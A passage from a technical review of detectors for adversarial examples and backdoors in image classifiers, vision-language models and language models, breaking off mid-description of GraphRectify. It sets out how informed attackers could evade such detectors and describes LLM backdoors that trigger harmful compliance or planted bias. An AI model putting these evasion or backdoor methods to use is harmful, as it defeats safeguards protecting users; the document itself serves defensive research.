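Shahriar and colleagues first consider attacks that fail. A perturbation changes the label only if it suits both the picture and the model. It may not if, for example, the attacker computed it on a substitute model or kept it very small to avoid notice, or a camera altered the picture afterwards. The original content then outweighs the perturbation in the target model's internal features, so a detector that examines the whole picture finds little unusual. Subtracting the content should make the perturbation easier to detect, whether or not the attack worked.

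NoiSec also argues that the target model is the right tool for examining the residual. An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation from the gradient of the target model or a similar one, and a backdoored model has memorised its trigger, so either pattern should strongly activate the target model's internal features. Harmless noise of the same size has no such connection to the model, so its activations should be weak and scattered. This happened in the linear example, where an aligned perturbation moved a feature about 55 times as far as random noise did. Real networks aren't linear, so the claim needs an experiment.

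Shahriar and colleagues called the malicious patterns non-robust features in the first version of their paper and non-generalizable features in the later version, which the computer-security conference ESORICS accepted in 2025. The new term fits triggers, because a checkerboard in the corner of a picture gives no information about the class of ordinary pictures. It fits perturbations less well, since Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network trained on perturbed, mislabelled images can classify ordinary ones, so at least some of the patterns do generalise. NoiSec works the same way under either description and needs only a target model that responds differently to malicious patterns and harmless noise.

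### From an input to an anomaly score

The first component is a denoising autoencoder $g$, a network that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. During training it receives pictures with added random noise $n$ and learns to return the clean versions, usually by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,g(x+n) - x\,\big\|^2.$$

For CIFAR-10, Shahriar and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and compressed the 3,072 input values into 1,024. Because the autoencoder can't store everything, it should learn to keep the content and drop the noise. For a new input $x'$, NoiSec computes the residual

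$$r = x' - g(x').$$

NoiSec then passes the residual $r$ through the target model as if it were an image and records the activations at the last hidden layer. These internal features are $\tau = F(r)$, where $F$ is the target model up to that layer. For the CIFAR-10 model, $\tau$ has 256 entries. The target model needs no retraining.

The last component decides whether $\tau$ is unusual. Shahriar and colleagues collect the features of residuals from clean inputs and fit a Gaussian mixture to them. This model describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with centres $\mu_k$, shapes $\Sigma_k$ and weights $\pi_k$:

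$$p(\tau) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\tau;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

The standard anomaly score for such a model is $s = -\log p(\tau)$, which is high when $\tau$ lies far from all the clouds. NoiSec sets a threshold from the scores of clean residuals and flags any input that scores above it. Fitting these components requires no examples of attacks. However, Shahriar and colleagues chose the Gaussian mixture because it performed best among the several anomaly detectors they tried, so attack data probably had some influence on the design.

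The residual is not exactly the perturbation. If an attacker has added $\delta$ to an original picture $x$, then

$$r = \delta + \big(x - g(x+\delta)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A perfect autoencoder would make it zero, but a real one loses some of the image. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) passed adversarial images through an autoencoder and subtracted the originals. The differences had the shapes of the original objects. NoiSec's target model therefore receives the perturbation mixed with traces of the image. Residuals from clean inputs contain similar traces, so the Gaussian mixture can learn to treat these traces as normal.

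### Earlier detectors based on a residual

MagNet, the detector that Meng and Chen built, makes less use of the target model. Meng and Chen assumed that natural pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures, and that an autoencoder trained on clean examples learns roughly where that part lies. An attacked picture should then be further from its reconstruction than a clean one. MagNet has two kinds of anomaly score:

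$$s_1 = \|x' - g(x')\|, \qquad s_2 = JS\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid g(x'))\big).$$

The first score is the size of the residual and doesn't involve the target model. The second compares the target model's class probabilities before and after reconstruction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is large when reconstruction changes the prediction, as it should if the autoencoder has removed a perturbation that caused the label. Meng and Chen found the second score more sensitive to powerful attacks. MagNet also gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original input. With this protection, a handwritten-digit classifier had over 99% accuracy under nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet.

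The two detectors differ most clearly on weak attacks and noisy inputs. Suppose two residuals are the same size, but one is an adversarial perturbation and the other is random noise. MagNet's first score is the same for both, and its second may also be the same if the perturbation is too weak to change the prediction. NoiSec could still distinguish them if the target model responds differently to the two patterns.

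Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the term "residual image" for something close to the opposite of NoiSec's residual. Near a given picture, a network with piecewise-linear units computes its class scores as $y = Mx + d$, for some matrix $M$ and vector $d$. Their residual image is the part of the picture that $M$ maps to zero:

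$$x_{ign} = x - M^{\dagger}(y - d), \qquad M x_{ign} = 0,$$

where $M^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $M$. This is the part of the picture that the network ignores. NoiSec looks for a pattern to which the target model responds strongly, so this kind of residual would be useless to it.

Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos used the ignored part differently. They observed that it was larger for an adversarial digit than for the original, and reasoned that it held evidence for the correct class. Simply adding it to the picture would leave the class scores unchanged as long as the linear approximation held, so they used only its signs. In the basic version of their method, they smoothed $x_{ign}$ and then repeatedly updated the picture:

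$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(x_{ign}) \odot |\nabla_x L|.$$

Each pixel moves in the direction of the ignored part by an amount that depends on how strongly the pixel affects the loss $L$ for the current label. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. After a fixed number of steps, the method flags the picture if the network's probability for its original label has fallen below a threshold.

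The test used 2,000 real and 2,000 adversarial digits for each of two attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the gradient-sign step until the label changes, while DeepFool repeatedly estimates the nearest class boundary and moves the picture towards it. The most accurate version of the detector caught 87.9% of the BIM examples and 94.7% of the DeepFool examples. Its precision was 87.6% and 88.4%, so it also flagged about 250 of the 2,000 real digits in each test. A false positive rate of about 12% is far too high for screening live inputs when attacks are rare. For BIM, combining the method with two detectors that use hidden-layer activations, and requiring all three to agree, cut the false alarms to about 6 in 2,000 real digits but caught only 60.1% of the attacks.

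### Results on six datasets

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiSec on pictures of clothing, everyday objects and traffic signs, on chest X-rays, on spoken commands converted into images, and on Wi-Fi signals that record human movement. They used five attacks: the single gradient-sign step, BIM, PGD, universal perturbations, and Square. Square makes random changes to blocks of pixels and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, so it needs no gradients.

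For each attack and dataset, NoiSec uses 100 adversarial inputs made with the target model (white-box) and 100 made with a separately trained surrogate (black-box). It creates the benign inputs by shuffling each perturbation and adding it back to the picture. Adversarial and benign inputs therefore contain the same amount of noise, so a detector has to tell them apart by how the noise is arranged. This is harder than telling attacked pictures from clean ones.

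The NoiSec paper first compared the internal features one at a time on CIFAR-10. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, showed a much clearer difference between malicious and clean residuals than between shuffled and clean ones. This supports the claim that the target model responds differently to malicious patterns, though the reported values are rescaled and don't give the size of the difference.

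The detection results were good on average. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five attacks for each dataset.

| Dataset | NoiSec, white-box | NoiSec, black-box | MagNet, white-box | MagNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Chest X-rays (Med-MNIST) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
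| Spoken commands | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Wi-Fi activity | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| All datasets | 0.932 | 0.875 | 0.655 | 0.612 |

Shahriar and colleagues also included two other detectors, Artifacts and Manda, which averaged 0.653 and 0.556 in the white-box setting. NoiSec had the highest AUROC in 57 of the 60 combinations of dataset, attack and setting, and tied for the highest in two. In the remaining one, white-box Square attacks against the clothing classifier, it scored 0.84 and MagNet scored 0.92.

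Some of the results behind the averages are weak. NoiSec's AUROC was 0.67 for black-box PGD on chest X-rays, so a benign X-ray would score higher than an attacked one about a third of the time. It was 0.70 for black-box universal perturbations on traffic signs. Black-box attacks succeeded less often than white-box ones, so missing them does less harm. But NoiSec was also meant to catch failed attacks as an early warning, and it did this poorly on X-rays.

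Each test used 100 attacked and 100 benign inputs, so individual results are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the margin of error is about ±0.07 for an AUROC of 0.67 and ±0.04 for an AUROC of 0.9. The overall advantage is too consistent to be chance, but small differences between attacks could be. The 100 benign inputs are too few to show that false positives are rare enough for practical use. Even one false alarm among them is a rate of 1%, which is far too high when attacks are rare.

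### Shuffled noise as the benign control

The choice of control accounts for part of NoiSec's lead over MagNet. MagNet's first score depends on the size of the residual, and the shuffled inputs contain as much noise as the attacked ones. On chest X-rays, MagNet's AUROC for the white-box gradient-sign attack was 0.36, well below chance, so the shuffled inputs usually got the higher anomaly score. This is probably because an autoencoder reproduces part of a smooth perturbation but removes finely scattered noise, leaving all of it in the residual. If a defender's ordinary inputs are mostly clean, the amount of noise is useful evidence, and MagNet should do better than it did here.

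The gap was also small on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Shahriar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 for NoiSec and 0.88 for MagNet on CIFAR-10. With 100 attacked inputs, a difference of 0.04 could well be due to chance.

The control also doesn't show how much the detection depends on the target model. Shuffling a perturbation breaks its alignment with the target model's gradient, but it also destroys any smooth patches or edges. Networks trained on images generally respond to such structure, whether or not an attacker put it there. NoiSec might therefore be detecting organised patterns in general, and the target model's close connection to the attack might matter less than Shahriar and colleagues suppose.

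For the three image-specific gradient attacks, the AUROC averaged over the six datasets was between 0.925 and 0.967 when the attacker used the target model (white-box). It was 0.07 to 0.08 lower when the attacker used the surrogate (black-box). Perturbations computed on the target model were easier to detect, as the argument predicts, but NoiSec kept most of its ability to detect these attacks when they were computed on the surrogate. The surrogate and the target learned from the same kind of data, so they may share features that the perturbation activates.

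Shared features are a less convincing explanation for Square, whose average AUROC fell only from 0.923 to 0.918. Square adds blocks of uniform colour, and shuffling the pixels turns those blocks into fine noise. A network could probably tell the blocks from the noise even if it had no connection to the attacked model. Passing the same residuals through a network trained on an unrelated task would test this. If that network separated them equally well, a defender would have no special reason to use the attacked model.

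This also matters for false positives, because image compression, reflections and dirt on a lens can all produce structured residuals, which shuffled noise doesn't represent. NoiSec's results show that it can ignore unstructured noise as strong as an attack, but its response to structured, harmless disturbances needs a separate test.

### Why noise-like perturbations can still be detectable

Most of the attacks in NoiSec's tests compute a perturbation for a single image. Zhang and colleagues found that such perturbations behave like noise when a network receives them alone. This finding is compatible with NoiSec's results because NoiSec only has to distinguish the perturbation's residual from that of shuffled noise.

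The Pearson correlation that Zhang and colleagues used ignores the overall strength of the response. Suppose a network with four classes gives the scores $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ to an attacked image, $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ to the isolated perturbation, and $(0.2, -0.2, -0.2, 0.2)$ to random noise. The last two vectors each have zero correlation with the first, so neither helps to predict the attacked image's scores. Yet the response to the perturbation is ten times as strong as the response to the noise. NoiSec can use this difference because its Gaussian mixture assigns a high anomaly score to features that are much larger than those of clean residuals. Shahriar and colleagues expect malicious residuals to have such features.

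The results for universal perturbations, which Zhang and colleagues found to carry recognisable features of their own, support this explanation. If NoiSec depended on the target model finding a class in the residual, these perturbations should be the easiest to detect. Instead, their average white-box AUROC was the lowest of the five attacks, at 0.918, while BIM, which tailors each perturbation to one image, had the highest, at 0.967. The gap between the two lowest averages is negligible, but there is no sign that perturbations with a class of their own are easier to detect.

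Traces of the image in the residual may also help. Removing the image deactivates many of the units through which an image-specific perturbation works, but a faint outline might keep some of them active. The residual would then retain more of the perturbation's effect than the exact perturbation would on its own. One could test this speculation by giving the target model the true $\delta$ instead of the residual and comparing the AUROC.

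NoiSec can detect a malicious residual this way, but detection doesn't reveal what the attack was meant to do, because the features can be abnormal without pointing to the attacker's class or the correct one. Its results are therefore not evidence that the target model can recover a meaning from an isolated perturbation.

### Attackers who know about NoiSec

Shahriar and colleagues describe one of their experiments as an adaptive attack, but the attacker adjusts only the strength of the perturbation. They ran BIM on CIFAR-10 with per-pixel limits from 0.0001 to 0.50. At limits below 0.002, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. A limit of 0.002 is about half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the image to an ordinary file would erase a perturbation that small. The success rate rose to 100% at a limit of 0.02. NoiSec's AUROC was mostly above 0.90 at limits of 0.002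 and above.

This shows that an attacker can't escape NoiSec just by making an ordinary perturbation weaker. It says little about an attacker who designs the perturbation with NoiSec in mind. Such an attacker would search for a $\delta$ that minimises

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda\, s(x+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The first term pushes the target model towards the wrong class $t$. The second lowers the anomaly score $s$, and $\lambda$ controls the balance between them. An attacker who knows NoiSec's components can compute the gradient of $s$, because the autoencoder, the target model and the Gaussian mixture are all differentiable. The usual attack algorithms then apply with no major change. In NoiSec's "white-box" experiments, the attacker knows the target model's weights, but the attacks don't use the detector. The appendices add the Carlini–Wagner attack,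 also without adapting it to evade NoiSec.

The search could succeed in two obvious ways. It might find a perturbation that the autoencoder reproduces along with the picture, so $g(x+\delta)$ is close to $x+\delta$ and the residual contains almost nothing. Or it might find a perturbation that appears in the residual but produces ordinary features when the target model receives it alone. The second possibility is a serious concern because, if a perturbation works only in combination with its image, as Zhang and colleagues found, the attacker can make it look harmless in isolation without losing much of its effect on the full picture. Neither search is certain to succeed within a small limit, but NoiSec's experiments don't include either.

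MagNet's results are a reason for caution about NoiSec. Meng and Chen report that when the attacker knew MagNet's parameters and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against the classifier and autoencoder together, every adversarial example succeeded. They then trained several autoencoders and chose one at random for each use, so that the attacker knew the set but not the choice. Accuracy on Carlini–Wagner examples rose from 0 to 80%. NoiSec could adopt the same precaution, though an attacker could respond by crafting a perturbation against all the autoencoders at once. In Nakkiran's experiment, one small perturbation satisfied a loss over eleven networks, which suggests that this can work.

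### How much clean data NoiSec needs

Shahriar and colleagues assume that the defender has only a small set of trusted clean examples, but they trained the autoencoder on each dataset's full training split. For CIFAR-10, this is 50,000 images, the same number that a classifier normally learns from.

With fewer images, the autoencoder would probably reproduce new pictures less accurately. More of each picture would remain in the residual, and the internal features of clean residuals would vary more. The Gaussian mixture would have to treat a wider range of features as normal, which would make attacks harder to detect. The drop in detection performance might be small, but the published AUROCs were measured with a defender who had much more data than the threat model allows.

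The mismatch matters most for backdoors. A defender with a full, trustworthy training set could train a clean classifier on it and avoid the backdoor. NoiSec would still help a defender who couldn't afford to train a large classifier, but the case for it is strongest when clean data are scarce.

### Backdoor triggers

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiSec on three backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. The BadNets attack put a checkerboard in the bottom right corner of the image and poisoned 5% of the training data. A label-consistent attack, which leaves the labels of poisoned examples correct, put checkerboards in all four corners, at a poisoning rate of 25%. WaNet's trigger was a slight warp of the whole image, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Attack success rates were almost 100% for BadNets, 78% for the label-consistent attack and 99% for WaNet.

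NoiSec's three AUROCs were 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.937. Shahriar and colleagues report that it did better overall than IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP, two specialised backdoor detectors that rely on the unusual stability of triggered predictions. The same procedure worked on both perturbations and triggers.

The mean is almost the same as the 0.932 for white-box adversarial attacks, but the two figures aren't comparable because the benign inputs were different. For the backdoor tests, Shahriar and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to 1,000 pictures instead of shuffling the triggers because, they explained, backdoored models are hypersensitive to harmless noise that resembles the trigger. That is reasonable, but it also means that such noise is a likely source of false positives. A scratch or a patterned label in the corner of a picture might activate the same features as the checkerboard.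 Gaussian noise spread over the whole picture is much easier than a scratch or label to distinguish from a small, regular patch.

The BadNets model is also a poor example of a hidden backdoor. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 76.81%, compared with 92% for each of the other two models, so a customer who tested it would probably reject it before any trigger appeared. The backdoored digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, by contrast, was as accurate as a clean one. The low accuracy may also mean that the poisoned training changed the model's features in ways that a better-made backdoor wouldn't, so its result may not carry over to a stealthier model.

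WaNet is a harder test of the method. A warped picture still looks natural, and an autoencoder may reproduce the warp instead of removing it, leaving little of the trigger in the residual. NoiSec's lowest AUROC on the three backdoors was 0.88, so it still detected the warp to a useful degree. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could train the backdoor with a trigger that the autoencoder reproduces almost exactly. This attacker has an advantage over one who attacks a finished classifier, because they can train the target model to respond to almost any pattern they choose.

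## Comparing an input's internal features with those of clean inputs

NoiSec subtracts most of the picture before it uses the target model, but an older and larger family of detectors passes the full input through the model, records the resulting internal features and checks whether they are unusual for the predicted class. If the model classifies a picture as a cat, the picture's features should resemble those of clean cat pictures in the training set. The general approach is still common. *Learning to Verify* (2026) observes that most of the methods it reviews depend on a score derived from the classifier's internal response.

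### Kernel density and dropout

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed, like Meng and Chen, that natural images fill only a small region of the space of possible images. They also assumed that each class has its own part of that region, and that a perturbation pushes an image out of the region but not all the way into the wrong class's part.

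To test for this, they measured how densely clean training examples surround the input at the last hidden layer. If $\phi(x)$ denotes the internal features of $x$, and $X_t$ the training images of the predicted class $t$, the score is

$$\hat K(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each training image contributes a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if its features are close to the input's. The constant $\sigma$ sets how close the features must be. If $\sigma$ is too small, a clean input that falls between training examples can get a low score. If it is too large, the score hardly varies across feature space.

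Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density for the correct class fell while that for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. So the attack moves features towards the wrong class, and the detector works only if those features stop short of where clean examples of that class lie.

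For inputs that get too close, Feinman and colleagues added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. They left dropout on at test time, ran each input through the network 50 times and measured the variance of the outputs. A high variance means the prediction depends on which units are active.

The CIFAR-10 results show that the two scores complement each other. When BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, the variance was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of cases, and the density was lower in 76.4%. When BIM continued well past that point, the variance was higher in only 4.0% of cases, so the network usually predicted the wrong label more consistently than it had predicted the original one. But the density was lower in 98.8% of cases. The longer attack apparently pushed the features past the class boundary into a region with few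 clean examples.

A logistic regression that combined the scores had an AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.902 on photographs of house numbers and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The benign inputs included images with as much random noise as the attacks added, so the detector wasn't simply measuring noise. However, the regression had learned from examples of the same attacks that it faced in the test, and none of those attacks tried to evade it. (This is the detector called Artifacts in the NoiSec comparison.)

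### One Gaussian per class

Kernel density treats a step of a given length the same in every direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead measured distance relative to how much clean features vary in each direction. They computed a mean for each class $c$ from its $N_c$ training images, and one covariance matrix for all $N$ images:

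$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of internal features. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ measures how much each feature typically varies around its class mean and which features vary together. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, $\hat\Sigma$ is an average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. The covariance of the whole dataset is larger because it also includes the differences between the class means.

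The practical reason for sharing one covariance matrix across classes is that a single class usually has too few examples, according to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022). CIFAR-100, for instance, has 100 classes with 500 training images each. If the network has 512 internal features, a covariance matrix estimated from one class's 500 images has no inverse, which the method needs. Pooling all 50,000 images usually solves this.

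The confidence score for an input is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features to a class mean. Lee and colleagues use the distance to the closest class, which is usually the predicted one, and flag inputs that are far from every class.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, and clean cats have mean $(4, 0)$ with variances of 1 and 0.04. The squared distance to the cat class is then

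$$D^2 = \frac{(f_1-4)^2}{1} + \frac{f_2^2}{0.04}.$$

The points $(5, 0)$ and $(4, 1)$ are both one unit from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 25. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common among cats, while the second is five standard deviations away because the second feature hardly varies among clean cats.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by a link with the softmax function. If every class really is Gaussian with the same covariance, and $\pi_c$ is the share of images in class $c$, Bayes' rule gives

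$$P(c \mid f) \propto \exp\!\Big(\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} f - \tfrac12 \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c\Big).$$

The part that is quadratic in $f$ is the same for every class and cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a softmax classifier computes. Other distributions lead to the same formula, so it doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that trained features might be. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This shows that the class means are well placed, but it is less informative about the rare clean inputs far from any mean, which cause false positives.

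The full detector combines scores from several layers. Lee and colleagues average each feature map over the image, compute a score $M_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, and take the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. They fit the weights $\alpha_\ell$ with a logistic regression on clean and attacked examples, and a layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. In their experiments, earlier layers often separated clean and attacked examples better than the last layer did. They also shift each input slightly in the direction that raises its score before measuring it, which can widen the gap between clean and abnormal inputs.

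The table gives AUROCs for a DenseNet network on CIFAR-10. The kernel-density detector in this comparison uses the classifier's highest class probability instead of the dropout variance.

| Detector | Attack used to fit the regression | Gradient sign | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | Same as in the test | 0.860 | 0.968 | 0.681 | 0.587 |
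| Kernel density and confidence | Gradient sign only | 0.860 | 0.031 | 0.683 | 0.532 |
| Mahalanobis | Same as in the test | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis | Gradient sign only | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.834 | 0.880 |

The AUROC of 0.031 means the detector ranked almost every BIM image as less suspicious than a clean one. The regression had probably learned from gradient-sign images that low confidence indicates an attack, but BIM produces wrong labels with high confidence. The Mahalanobis detector avoided this reversal. It did worst on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for very small perturbations and so presumably displace the features least. All four attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the table has no results for attackers who know about the detector.

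### When an attack leaves the clean distribution

The two-feature example also shows when the method should fail. Suppose there is also a dog class with mean $(0, 0)$ and the same variances, and the network picks the class with the nearer mean. It then labels an input "cat" whenever the first feature exceeds 2, and the second feature has no effect on the label. An attack on a typical dog picture has to raise the first feature from about 0 to more than 2.

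Suppose the attacked picture lands at $(2.5, 1)$. Its squared distance from the cat mean is $2.25 + 25 = 27.25$, and if clean cats are Gaussian, only about one in a million lies further out. Now suppose it lands at $(2.5, 0.1)$. The squared distance is $2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$, and about 29% of clean cats lie further out. The classifier labels both pictures "cat". A threshold of 9.2, which flags 1% of clean cats, catches the first picture and misses the second.

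The detector relies on a side effect of the attack. Moving the second feature doesn't help the attacker, but an attack designed without considering the detector may move it anyway, because the same pixels affect many features. A real network has hundreds of features, so an ordinary attack has many chances to leave such a trace. An attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to avoid leaving one, so detectors that do well against ordinary attacks often fail against such attackers.

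Perturbations made of non-robust features should be harder to detect by this comparison than adversarial bugs, because clean images have those features too. But a picture of a car perturbed with the non-robust features of a cat still has the robust features of a car, and few clean images combine the two.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, found signs that attacked images mix features of their original class with features of the class the classifier mistakes them for. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each unit contributed to a decision, on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. In a picture of a car that an attack had turned into a "cat", some units contributed as they do for clean cars and others as they do for clean cats. In a projection of the contributions for many images, the clean images formed ten clusters,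 one per class, and the attacked images formed another. A detector trained on these contributions had an AUROC of about 0.97.

Fidel and colleagues suggest that the surviving car pattern came from robust features and the cat pattern from non-robust ones. They call this speculation, and a single picture is weak evidence for it. Still, the separate cluster suggests that ordinary attacks often produce combinations of features that clean images lack, even if the perturbation carries real information about the class. A detector loses this advantage if an attack reproduces the full set of internal features of a clean cat image.

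### Attacked images in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text. It has no fixed list of classes, so a detector can't compare an input with a class mean. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which looks for features that attacks tend to activate. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network that Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition. The autoencoder describes a layer's activations using 64 of its 32,768 features at a time.

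SAEgis first needs some clean and some attacked images. The model divides each image into pieces called tokens, and the autoencoder gives feature $i$ an activation $a_{i,t}$ at each token $t$. The score of a feature on image $x$ is

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot \log\big(1 + n_i(x)\big),$$

where $n_i(x)$ is the number of tokens at which the feature is active. The score is therefore high for features that respond strongly, and higher still if they respond across much of the picture. SAEgis keeps the 256 features whose average score is most elevated on attacked images. For a new image, it counts how many of the 256 are active at a typical token and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the value that 2% of a separate set of 100 clean images exceed.

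The tests ran three attacks on one model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, using two collections of ordinary images and one of medical images. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. When the features, the threshold and the test images came from the same collection, a version that averaged the counts from three layers caught 97.0% of attacks, and 97.7% of the images it flagged were attacked. When the test images came from a different collection, these figures were 96.2% and 93.1%. A simpler detector, which compared the model's raw activations with the averages for clean and attacked images, caught 99.9% of attacks on images from a different collection, but only 71.4% of the images it flagged were attacked.

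SAEgis exceeded its 2% target for false alarms when it was used on a different collection of images. In one test, it learned its features and threshold from medical images and was then tested on ordinary ones. It detected all 100 images made with FOA-Attack, the newest of the three attacks, with a precision of 81.9%. That implies about 22 false alarms among the 100 clean images, 11 times the target rate. Clean images from a new source can activate more of the chosen features than the calibration images did, so a user whose images change over time would have to keep resetting the threshold.

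Relying on a single layer was also a problem when the attack changed. With features chosen using an older attack, SSA-CWA, the layer that passes visual information to the language part of the model caught only 35 of 100 images made with M-Attack. The first layer of the vision part caught 91, and the three-layer version caught 99. The likely reason is that different attacks leave similar fine textures in a picture but shift its overall meaning in different ways. SAEgis also did well on FOA-Attack in this setting, but that adds little evidence beyond the M-Attack result because the two attacks activate nearly the same features at every layer examined.

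The size of the autoencoder's reconstruction error did not help detect attacks, because it barely differed between clean and attacked images. MagNet had relied partly on this kind of error, but measured it in pixels instead of activations.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* does not report testing SAEgis against an attacker who knows about it. The three attacks it uses are designed to transfer between vision-language models, not to evade SAEgis. The developers also plan to publish the autoencoders' weights, which will help other researchers check the results but also give an attacker most of the detector.

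### Triggered prompts in language models

The same kind of feature can expose backdoors in language models, where the trigger is a phrase or a condition in the prompt. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors activate the same features. When triggered, their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge a sentence's sentiment, or misbehave in other ways.

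They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and to its clean original, and ranked each autoencoder feature $i$ by the size of its average shift:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{backdoored},\,i} - z_{\text{clean},\,i}\big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of the feature. Because the prompts are identical, any shift must come from the attacker's changes to the model. In Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, five features were among the ten most shifted for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although that backdoor had not been used to select the features. The features therefore help produce the behaviour.

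To detect triggers, Mahmoud and colleagues took ten features from a single backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. They trained a small classifier on these features to tell that backdoor's triggered prompts from clean ones, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Each clean test prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger removed, which is a good control because the detector can't succeed by recognising the prompt's subject.

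The average AUROC ranged from 0.601 to 0.807 over six language models. Even these modest averages are somewhat inflated, because each uses the better of two classifiers for that model and includes the backdoor used for training. For Qwen3-8B, the average is 0.784 with that backdoor and 0.76 without it. The Qwen3-8B average also excludes a backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues implanted by editing the weights directly, on which the AUROC was 0.523, close to chance. The best single feature often outperformed the classifier, averaging 0.822 on Qwen3-8B, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to use.

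The five shared features also failed to detect a different kind of backdoor, and hardly activated on it. A model that had learned to associate 2027 with Israel began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions that mentioned the year. The only two features that reliably controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features mark a switch into a different mode of behaviour, and that a narrow bias like this doesn't require such a switch.

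They didn't test against informed attackers, which they list as one of the study's limitations. They also warn that an attacker could use their findings to design backdoors that avoid the monitored features.

### Moving a detector to another classifier

Each of these detectors is tied to one classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes detectors based on internal representations as tightly coupled to the classifier's architecture. If the owner replaces the classifier, the stored class means, feature lists and thresholds no longer apply. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to transfer a trained detector to a new classifier.

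GraphRectify takes features from four stages of an image classifier and turns each stage into a vector of 128 numbers, $v_1$ to $v_4$. It links two stages more strongly the more their vectors point in the same direction, and ignores the link if they point in opposing directions:

$$A_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\, \cos(v_i, v_j)\big) \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

The detector mixes each vector with those of the stages linked to it, over two rounds. A small network then converts the result into a probability that the input is adversarial. The detector learns from clean images and PGD versions of them. It classifies an input by how the responses at different depths relate to one another, rather than by comparing them with a class mean.

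After a change of classifier, GraphRectify keeps the part that reads the links fixed. It learns new vectors $v_i^{\text{new}}$ from the new classifier and adds a small correction:

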